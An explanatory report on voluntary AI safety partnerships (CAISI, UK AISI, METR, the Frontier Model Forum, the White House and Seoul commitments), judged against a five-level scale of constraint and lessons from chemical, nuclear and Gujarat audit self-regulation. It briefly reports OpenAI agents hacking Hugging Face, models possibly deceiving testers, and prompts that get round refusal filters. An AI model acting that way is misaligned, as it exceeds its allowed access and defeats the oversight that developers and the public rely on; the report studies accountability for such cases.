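# Industry, academic and government collaboration on AI safety: which partnerships exist and how much they constrain developers

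## Who works with whom on AI safety, and what counts as a constraint

Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, work on safety with governments, outside researchers, universities and each other. Most of this work depends on agreements that a company may refuse or leave. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days to study how its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI chose the range of dates they could study. It could also remove non-public information from their findings before publication, except for an outline of these terms, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

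The researchers found OpenAI forthcoming and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. But OpenAI decided how much they could examine and had the final say over which non-public facts they could publish. Whether this arrangement constrains OpenAI depends on how one defines a constraint and on what OpenAI would have done without the researchers.

### Five kinds of partnership

The United States and Britain each run a government institute that tests AI models, and developers give both institutes access under voluntary agreements. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its public release.

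The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and since the autumn of 2026 its official name has been CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models are capable of without those limits. Developers decide what to do after a test, and NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements".

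CAISI cannot order a company to do anything. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and must arrange voluntary agreements and lead evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it an ally of the industry as well as a check on it.

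CAISI is also small. It gets $10 million a year in federal money, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials were to move there. Critics fear that politics will influence CAISI's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI still publishes some research, despite a claim in the ABC News story that it has stopped. NIST has a CAISI draft open for comment until February 2027 on how to measure what an AI system adds to its user's abilities.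 In August, members of Congress asked specifically why CAISI no longer published its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI; called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It is by far the better funded of the two institutes but has no more legal power. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

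That goodwill lapsed for a while in September 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Later that month, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 12 October, UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after what the Cabinet Office described as work with developers and the US government (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The British AI minister said that access before release would continue (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Access resumed within weeks, but UK AISI could not legally require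 it.

Governments also collect voluntary commitments from several companies at once. These are public promises that no law obliges a company to keep. The current American example is the White House Accord of September 2026, for which President Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, according to ABC News, his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

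Independent evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and the government that test models or review a developer's safety claims. METR, a California non-profit funded mainly by donations, studies what AI agents can do unaided and how they misbehave. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR estimates was worth roughly $400,000. Apollo Research, a London organisation initially funded by philanthropic grants, looks for signs that a model is deceiving the people who train and use it. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory in California also funded by donors, builds software for examining how models behave and why.

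None of the three can require a company to let it in, so an evaluator that wants to return has to stay on tolerable terms with the developer it is judging. METR acknowledges that while drafting and editing its findings on OpenAI, it was conscious that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. METR can also speak in public. It has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's campaign for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

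Rival developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It is an industry association funded by its member companies, which use it to exchange information about threats and develop common safety practices. It has no authority to inspect or punish its members.

Research funding is the loosest of the five ties. Governments, companies and charities pay for work on AI safety at universities and elsewhere; UK AISI, for example, is putting more than £15 million into grants. This funding creates no duty for any developer. If it constrains developers at all, it does so indirectly, when a funded researcher finds something that a company has to answer or invents a method that a company adopts.

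### Five levels of constraint

People use "accountability" for everything from a published document to a court order, which makes claims about these partnerships hard to compare. A five-step scale, applied in the same way to every developer, makes comparison easier.

1. The developer discloses something that it would otherwise have kept to itself, either to the public or to a partner. The transcripts that OpenAI showed to METR belong here, and so does any unreleased model that a company lends to CAISI.
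2. The developer repairs a fault that a partner has reported, such as a way of getting round a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack.
3. The developer delays a release or limits it, for instance by offering a model only to selected customers.
4. The developer stops a project altogether.
5. The developer cannot leave the agreement.

The first four steps are listed roughly in order of how much the company stands to lose. Disclosure may embarrass it somewhat. A repair takes engineers' time but often improves the product, so a developer has its own reasons to make one. A delay postpones income and gives rivals a chance to gain ground, and abandoning a project can mean losing the whole investment.

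Level five, being unable to leave, describes the terms of an arrangement rather than a particular act. A law requiring developers to report accidents would be at level five even if it required only disclosure. Conversely, a company might shelve a model after talking with a government tester (level four) under an agreement it could have ended at any time. Judging a partnership therefore requires looking at both what the developer did and whether it was free to do otherwise.

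British law imposes few of the stronger constraints on developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that UK AISI is not a regulator. The committee found that while companies cooperate only by choice, the government cannot count on seeing new models early, hearing about incidents, or getting a company to act when the two disagree in their assessment of a model. The ten gaps it identified in the British framework include the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment. These findings concern what the state can require, and companies may still do a good deal voluntarily.

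Developers also make commitments of their own in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A framework may include a promise of a delay or even a halt, but the developer can usually rewrite its own framework, so the promise does not reach level five unless somebody else can enforce it.

### What the developer would have done anyway

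Suppose a government tester finds a prompt that gets a new model to write working attack software. The tester reports it, and the developer fixes the flaw before release. This counts as a repair, level two on the scale. But the developer's own security staff were probably attacking the same model in the same weeks, and they might have found the flaw a few days later, only after release, or never. The tester's real contribution is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what the developer would have done without the partnership.

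Official accounts seldom address whether companies would have made the same safety improvements without outside involvement. The British government says in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that companies and UK AISI use the institute's findings to strengthen the safeguards on models. The companies agree in general terms. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that in October 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported voluntary work with the British and American institutes to test and strengthen their safeguards. I take these statements as fair evidence that improvements happened, but as much weaker evidence that they would not have happened otherwise, since the institutes want to show results and the companies gain from looking cooperative. OpenAI also says that the outside assessment of the Hugging Face incident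 "informed its own analysis", which would be true whether the outsiders overturned that analysis or added a detail to it.

The same difficulty arises when a developer gives something up. In late November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This is clearly a level-three event. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a further delay would depend on whether "we", meaning Anthropic, are satisfied with progress by January. Counting the six-week delay as the effect of a partnership would require evidence that a partner had pressed for it.

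The error can also run the other way. A developer that expects government testers may search harder for faults beforehand and fix what it finds. The testers then find little and appear to have changed nothing, even though the developer made those fixes because it expected to be tested. A count of reported faults would miss this effect.

To separate these cases, it would help to know whether the developer had already tested for the fault and missed it, and whether it was already planning to release the model when the outsider objected. A dated internal record of the decision would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see one.

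### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory and the history of other industries give some reason to expect one outcome over another when companies police themselves, but they cannot establish that a particular AI developer behaved as expected. The texts of the agreements are more reliable evidence, because they usually show what a company has to do and whether it may leave. That is almost enough to settle level five, but the texts do not show whether a company complies or does more than they require.

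Case reports of tests and investigations come closest to showing cause and effect, because they follow a single fault from discovery to repair. But they are a selected sample, because a developer that refuses access leaves no test to report. A developer with a redaction right (a contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication) can also influence what the published reports contain. Studies that score companies against their promises avoid part of this problem by asking every developer the same questions. However, they mostly measure what companies publish, so a company can score well by writing good documents.

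Changes in company promises over time show whether companies keep them once they become hard to keep, which the original text can't show. But several pressures tend to arrive together. If a company weakens a promise in the same year that a rival overtakes it and a new law takes effect, we can't tell from the date alone which event led to the change. Studies of research funding have a similar problem. They can trace who funds whom and compare the conclusions of researchers with and without company money, but any difference may arise because the company chose to fund people who already agreed with it.

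## Why each side cooperates, and what other industries' records predict

Outsiders given access to an unreleased model may find something embarrassing, but the developer also benefits. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and state hacking that few companies have. Testers can find faults before release that customers would otherwise find afterwards. The company can also tell buyers, journalists and ministers that outsiders have tested its model, which may help it avoid stricter rules.

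Some governments offer that last reward openly. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe how Mexican factories that earn a "clean" certificate can in effect put off inspections and possible fines, and how regulators in Japan and Europe have threatened stricter rules to push companies into voluntary programmes. The wish for a better reputation is strongest in industries the public already distrusts. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations imposed codes on their members only where citizens and officials thought the industry unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

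Governments want access to AI systems because they cannot plan for systems they have never examined, and because most of the people who understand them work for the companies. Independent evaluators get data they could not find elsewhere and some influence over what a developer does next. Academics get grants, models and computing power that few university budgets can cover. The bargain favors developers, who can usually do without any one of these partners, whereas an evaluator can do very little without access to models.

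### When a promise is worth keeping

A simple rule describes the developer's side of the bargain. It keeps a promise when

c ≤ pL + b

Here c is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that somebody notices a breach, L is what the developer loses if somebody notices, and b is the direct benefit of keeping the promise, such as a safer product that customers prefer.

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model until it passes certain tests, and the tests are going badly. In this invented example, waiting would cost $200 million in lost sales (c), a breach that came to light would cost $300 million in lost customers and political trouble (L), and the extra testing is worth $20 million to the company in its own right (b). If outsiders have a 30% chance of noticing a breach (p = 0.3), keeping the promise is worth $110 million (0.3 × 300 + 20). That is less than the cost of waiting,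 so the developer releases the model. If the chance is 90%, keeping the promise is worth $290 million (0.9 × 300 + 20), and the developer waits. With the penalty unchanged, the decision flips at p = 0.6.

The rule also helps separate what a partnership adds from what the developer would have done anyway. If b alone is larger than c, the developer would run the tests without a promise. A partnership changes the outcome only for actions whose cost lies between b and pL + b, which is between 20 and 290 in the example with p = 0.9. A developer can therefore build an excellent record of keeping promises by promising only what it would have done anyway.

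The rule treats c as fixed, though a rival's release can raise it suddenly. It also assumes that people can recognise a breach, but many promises are vague and the company can often rewrite its own. L covers only the developer's loss, while much of the harm may fall on the public or on other developers. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry, which tempts each company to leave the effort to the rest. A catastrophe could also cause more damage than a company can pay for, and beyond that point a worse catastrophe adds nothing to L. Finally, some people in companies keep promises because they think they should. The rule therefore shows the direction of the financial pressure, but a particular company may still resist it.

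### Why an evaluator may go easy

The chance p depends on an outsider both finding the breach and reporting it plainly. If, again with invented numbers, an evaluator finds nine breaches in ten but describes only a third of those clearly enough for a reader to recognise them as breaches, then p is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and the developer in the example goes back to releasing early. Better tests would barely help, because even finding every breach would raise p only to about 0.33 if the reporting stayed the same.

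An evaluator that hopes to be invited back can usually go easy on a developer without lying. It can use gentler wording, leave an awkward finding for a later paper, or decide that a borderline case doesn't count. METR described a mild form of this pressure in its admission about its judgement calls on OpenAI. An evaluator that gave in more completely would have less reason to mention it.

Published reports can also become milder through the choice of evaluators, who differ in how strict they are. If developers invite back the lenient ones and drop the strict ones, the published reports will be lenient even if every author is sincere.

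However, a reputation for honesty is commercially valuable to an evaluator, because its approval is useful to a developer only as long as other people believe it. Whether this incentive is enough to keep evaluators honest depends on who is paying attention, and three other industries offer evidence.

### Responsible Care: promises without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

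Members signed up to ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, a company had to run a programme to reduce its waste, for instance, but could decide how much waste to cut. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

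Scholars disagreed about what to expect from such a scheme. Many economists predicted that dirty companies would join to hide among clean ones, and that members would do the paperwork but skip the expensive part. Others thought that embarrassment in front of peers, new professional norms and shared know-how could substitute for penalties. In terms of the rule, they expected peer pressure to raise L and shared know-how to lower c.

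King and Lenox could test this because federal law makes American plants report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies were more likely to join if they were big, well known or more polluting than their peers. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap kept its direction but was no longer statistically significant. They therefore advise caution about saying that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did no good.

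Over the same ten years the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The trade association could have honestly cited that figure, but it would not have shown whether Responsible Care worked. Progress across the industry sped up after 1990 because companies outside the programme improved faster, while members kept improving at about their old pace.

Companies may have joined because they were finding it hard to clean up, in which case they would look bad in any comparison, whatever the programme did. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for influences on a company's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow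 more likely to join, but would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method fails if Dow applies lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger have to assume that this mostly doesn't happen.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership offset about four years of progress. This result is worse for the programme than King and Lenox's, but both studies found that, before outside certification was introduced, the programme did not make its members cleaner than non-members.

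The same two economists found the reverse for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that joining cut accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a fall of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. The results probably differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution spreads to the neighbours. In the rule's terms, b is large for accidents and small for pollution. Likewise, a developer may need little persuading to fix a flaw that makes its product look bad, but much more to delay a product whose risks fall mainly on other people.

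In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring independent certification of all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that such programmes work when campaigners or the threat of regulation can discipline members. He thought they also need impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

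Like the chemical companies, AI developers write their own safety frameworks, choose their own thresholds and share a reputation that any one of them can damage. There are far fewer AI developers, however, which may help. The theory of collective action that King and Lenox draw on holds that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the common good to bear most of the cost themselves. But AI safety programmes are harder to evaluate. The law required every chemical plant to count its pollution in the same units, which is how researchers discovered that Responsible Care was not working. There is no comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is, so a weak programme can more easily pass for a strong one.

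### INPO: peer review with a regulator in the background

The best-known success of self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by December the American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They believed that a second accident anywhere could close them all. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes a surprisingly successful transformation of the industry's safety standards.

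INPO's staff and visiting engineers from other companies examine each plant's equipment, procedures, personnel and management. By the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. According to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), INPO then grades each plant from one to five, and at an annual meeting its president shows the grades to all the chief executives together, company by company. One of the executives described this as "management by embarrassment".

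This works only because the grades stay confidential. INPO at first sent its full evaluations to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of these reports and found the inspectors "pulling their punches" because the chief executives who ran INPO were nervous about blunt criticism in writing. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and its later chief executive James Ellis said that discussions became more candid. The episode supports the theory that evaluators soften their reports for people they depend on. Secrecy let the inspectors be franker with the company, but it left the public knowing less.

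Frank private criticism does not always work either. INPO found that managers at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant were failing to enforce standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. A stern letter from INPO's president and a private meeting with the chief executive changed too little. Eventually INPO convened a panel from across the industry. The panel's harsh findings led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement, a much stronger constraint than having to make a repair. The managers' successors carried out the reforms.

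Companies that fell short of INPO's standards risked more than embarrassment. Ellis, in a presentation on why the institute works, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds companies to account. Devanney argues in a blog post that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and that federal law had in effect made the plants insure each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had about 4,000 staff and an annual budget of $1 billion in 2012, can also close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the rule's terms, regular expert inspections made p high, and the possibility of closure made L enormous.

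It is harder to establish how much safer INPO made the industry. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) notes that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s, but this mainly measures reliability. The risk of unplanned outages also fell, most of all at the plants with the worst records. But Taylor and Wolak list other causes from the same decades, including mergers that put reactors into fewer hands, prices that rewarded plants for staying on line, and competitive electricity markets. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so there is no outside group to compare them with. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the findings of reviews after nuclear accidents.

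The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, in *Safety is not proprietary*, called for the oil industry to transform its own safety culture and for stronger government oversight. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission saw three parallels between oil and nuclear power: an industry's reputation may depend on its worst member, its companies know more than any government body could, and none of them can operate without government permission. The first two apply well to AI, but the third does not, since neither the United States nor Britain makes developers obtain a licence like a reactor's before they release a model. The commission also doubted that the American Petroleum Institute could set reliable safety standards while acting as the oil industry's chief lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared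 for risks*. The same doubt applies to any AI industry body that both sets safety standards and lobbies for developers.

Competition is another difference. For most of INPO's history, regulators set the price of electricity, so a company risked losing little to rivals by shutting a reactor for repairs and stood to gain little by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worried that open markets were changing this. Power that costs a nuclear plant about $15 per megawatt-hour to produce had sold for as much as $3,000 during shortages, which tempts owners to keep running reactors they would otherwise shut down. A frontier AI developer in a close race faces a similar temptation with every major release.

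The public could also do without nuclear power, because other kinds of power plant make electricity. Taylor and Wolak argue that this gave nuclear companies a reason to police each other that banks lacked, because everyone regarded finance as indispensable and a scandal could not close the whole sector. As governments and businesses come to rely on AI, its developers may lose that reason too.

### Gujarat: who chooses the auditor

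The Indian state of Gujarat has tested what happens when a company picks and pays its own inspector. From 1996 the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year and send the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

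In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to put a randomly chosen half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The researchers, rather than the plant, assigned the auditor, also at random. A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

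Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from bringing in better auditors. The researchers attribute the old behaviour to the market, because an auditor gains from "a reputation for leniency" when plants can shop around. They found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in this market, but the premium was clearly not enough to prevent false reporting.

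Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, because the board rarely punished the others. Plants at more than ten times the legal limit received a closure warning or lost their power or water in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for plants just over the limit. Honest reporting changed a plant's behaviour when punishment was likely. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average fall also depends on a few extremely dirty plants and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they give reasons for thinking those readings are genuine.

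The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one did. Random assignment without a decent fee might have produced cheap, careless audits, and a decent fee without repeat measurements might only have raised auditors' incomes. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion experiment in which doubling the inspection rate for some plants, with the extra visits made at random, raised compliance only slightly. The paper estimates that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. The audit trial's results persuaded the board to make random assignment of auditors the rule across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

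The main parallel with AI evaluation is that developers usually choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. But evaluators are often rewarded with access instead of a fee, as METR was at OpenAI, so a reform that changed only who pays would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Other parts of the Gujarat system would be difficult to copy. Engineers agree on how to measure the waste in a pipe, the law sets a limit on it, and a second team can sample the same pipe ten days later. Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, and repeating a test requires the developer to grant access again. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to draw from in the first year. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so assigning them at random would change less.

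### Capture or cooperation

People who distrust partnerships between regulators and industry usually cite regulatory capture, which Taylor and Wolak define as the tendency of companies and their regulators to develop relationships that benefit both and harm the public. Capture can happen without bribes, because officials may hope for a job in the industry, and they come to rely on its experts to tell them what is normal. Taylor and Wolak's main example is Fannie Mae, the large American mortgage company that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. It found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives, paid well-known economists for work arguing that it posed no serious risk to taxpayers, and got officials to have critical reports rewritten.

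Someone who holds this view would object that a voluntary testing agreement brings officials as close to a company as a regulator would be, but without a regulator's powers, and that over time they are likely to adopt the company's idea of an acceptable risk. The proposed remedy is to keep officials at a distance from the companies. American nuclear regulators, for example, must decide licensing cases on evidence presented at public hearings and may not discuss a pending case in private with the parties. Taylor and Wolak concede that this procedure is slow and favours companies that can afford a long case.

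Supporters of cooperative regulation worry instead that a distant regulator never learns enough to be useful. They argue that government rules are often intrusive and inefficient, and that companies find ways round them. Engineers will show an inspector they trust where the real problems are, and professional pride can lead them to achieve things that no rule anticipates. These supporters still want coercion held in reserve. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, borrows the phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on" to make the point that most companies may comply willingly, but only if somebody can force the few who would otherwise profit from everyone else's restraint.

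Both camps want cooperation backed by a credible threat, but they disagree about whether officials who work closely with a company will still be willing to carry it out. Some commentators say that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leaves much of its oversight to INPO and often adopts INPO's standards as its own. Supporters of cooperation can see this as making good use of the people who know most, while critics can see a regulator that has stopped regulating. The three records count against cooperation with no threat behind it, though they do not settle the argument. Responsible Care had no penalties and failed to reduce its members' pollution relative to other firms, while INPO and the Gujarat auditors each had an authority behind them that could shut a plant.

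### What to look for in AI

If these mechanisms carry over to AI, the evidence on partnerships should show the following.

1. Developers will disclose information and repair faults fairly readily, delay releases seldom, and almost never abandon a project because a partner objected. Several expensive delays that plainly followed from an outsider's findings would count against this prediction.
2. Developers will keep promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a document by a certain date, more reliably than promises about what happens inside the company.
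3. When competition makes a promise expensive, the developer will more often rewrite it than openly break it. Promises that a law backs should hold up better.
4. Evaluators who need another invitation will publish milder findings than evaluators whose access is secure, or will keep their sharpest criticism for private meetings. The best test would be the same evaluator working under both sets of terms, as in Gujarat.
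5. Developers that join a voluntary scheme will behave much like similar developers that stay out, except where the safer course also pays. With so few frontier developers, and most of the leading ones inside at least one scheme, this will be hard to check.
6. If the capture argument is right, government testers will drift towards the companies' view of acceptable risk as the two sides work more closely together. If the cooperative argument is right, developers will do more of their own accord for an institute with legal powers behind it than for one without.

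## What developers have promised governments in writing

Since July 2023 the leading developers have made five main sets of written promises to the American and British governments: eight commitments at the White House, safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, testing agreements with what is now CAISI, memoranda with the British government, and the White House Accord of September 2026. As far as their terms are public, none lets a government stop a release, sets a penalty for a broken promise or prevents a company from leaving, so none reaches level five on the scale of constraint. They differ in what a developer hands over, who judges whether a model is too dangerous, and how much of the text is public.

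### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden's White House announced the first set in July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight others, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks;
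2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell when sound or images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
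7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change.

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept some of these promises, such as publishing a report with a new model. Others, such as working towards sharing information, don't have a defined endpoint, so a company could claim to have kept them after meeting an official twice.

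The promises also cover less than the list suggests. Those about particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant more powerful than systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this wording would let a developer that only matched the leader skip outside testing, even if its model was just as dangerous. The promised reports accompany public releases, so a company need not publish one for a model it uses only internally.

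The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but did not specify which government's regulations. A company could argue that state or European law has already ended its promises, while a critic could reply that they last until Congress acts. The document has no procedure for withdrawing.

It has no penalty either, though American consumer law might provide one. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has punished several for breaking promises about privacy. In principle, it could treat a published safety promise the same way. It would have to show that the promise was definite enough to mislead a reasonable customer and that it mattered to the customer's choice of product. That would be easier if a company had failed to publish a promised report than if it had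 failed to "prioritise" research.

### The promise to stop, made in Seoul

The strongest promise in any of the five sets is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in May 2024 at an AI summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul. Others joined later. The signatories included most of the big American developers, as well as Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China.

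Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The company would define thresholds, the levels of severe risk it considered intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. It would assess its models against these thresholds before release and, where appropriate, during training. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below a threshold. On paper, this promise reaches level four, because keeping it might require a developer to abandon a project.

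However, the company makes every judgement in this process. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at giving a novice serious help in making a dangerous virus, and its tests suggest that a new model crosses it. The developer adds filters that block questions about viruses, tests again and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can then release the model, even if a government tester thinks the filters are easy to get round. The signatories agreed to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but they did not agree to follow it.

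A developer can also change its threshold. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they did so publicly and gave reasons. Some flexibility is sensible, because a threshold written in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company that finds its own limit too expensive can also replace it and publish an explanation without breaking the Seoul commitments.

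The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company decides when this exception applies. The companies also promised to share more detailed information with their home governments, as appropriate.

### The American testing agreements

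Under the Seoul commitments, developers mostly hand over documents, whereas the American testing agreements give officials the models themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

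Both agreements outlasted the Biden administration. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements announced on 5 May 2026 extended the arrangement to Google, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's 2024 announcement is about safety throughout, but the 2026 one never uses the word. In it, NIST describes testing for capabilities that bear on national security and lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among its aims. It also no longer mentions the British institute. Developers still provide models before release, so they may be handing over as much as before, but the testers' priorities have changed. Specialists from across the government may now take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings, which may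 make some findings harder to publish.

Both announcements summarise the agreements without giving their wording. Outsiders cannot tell from them how long before a release the testers receive a model, whether CAISI may publish its findings over a company's objection, or how much notice either side must give before leaving. These details matter because, for example, a right to test a model the day before its launch would be worth very little.

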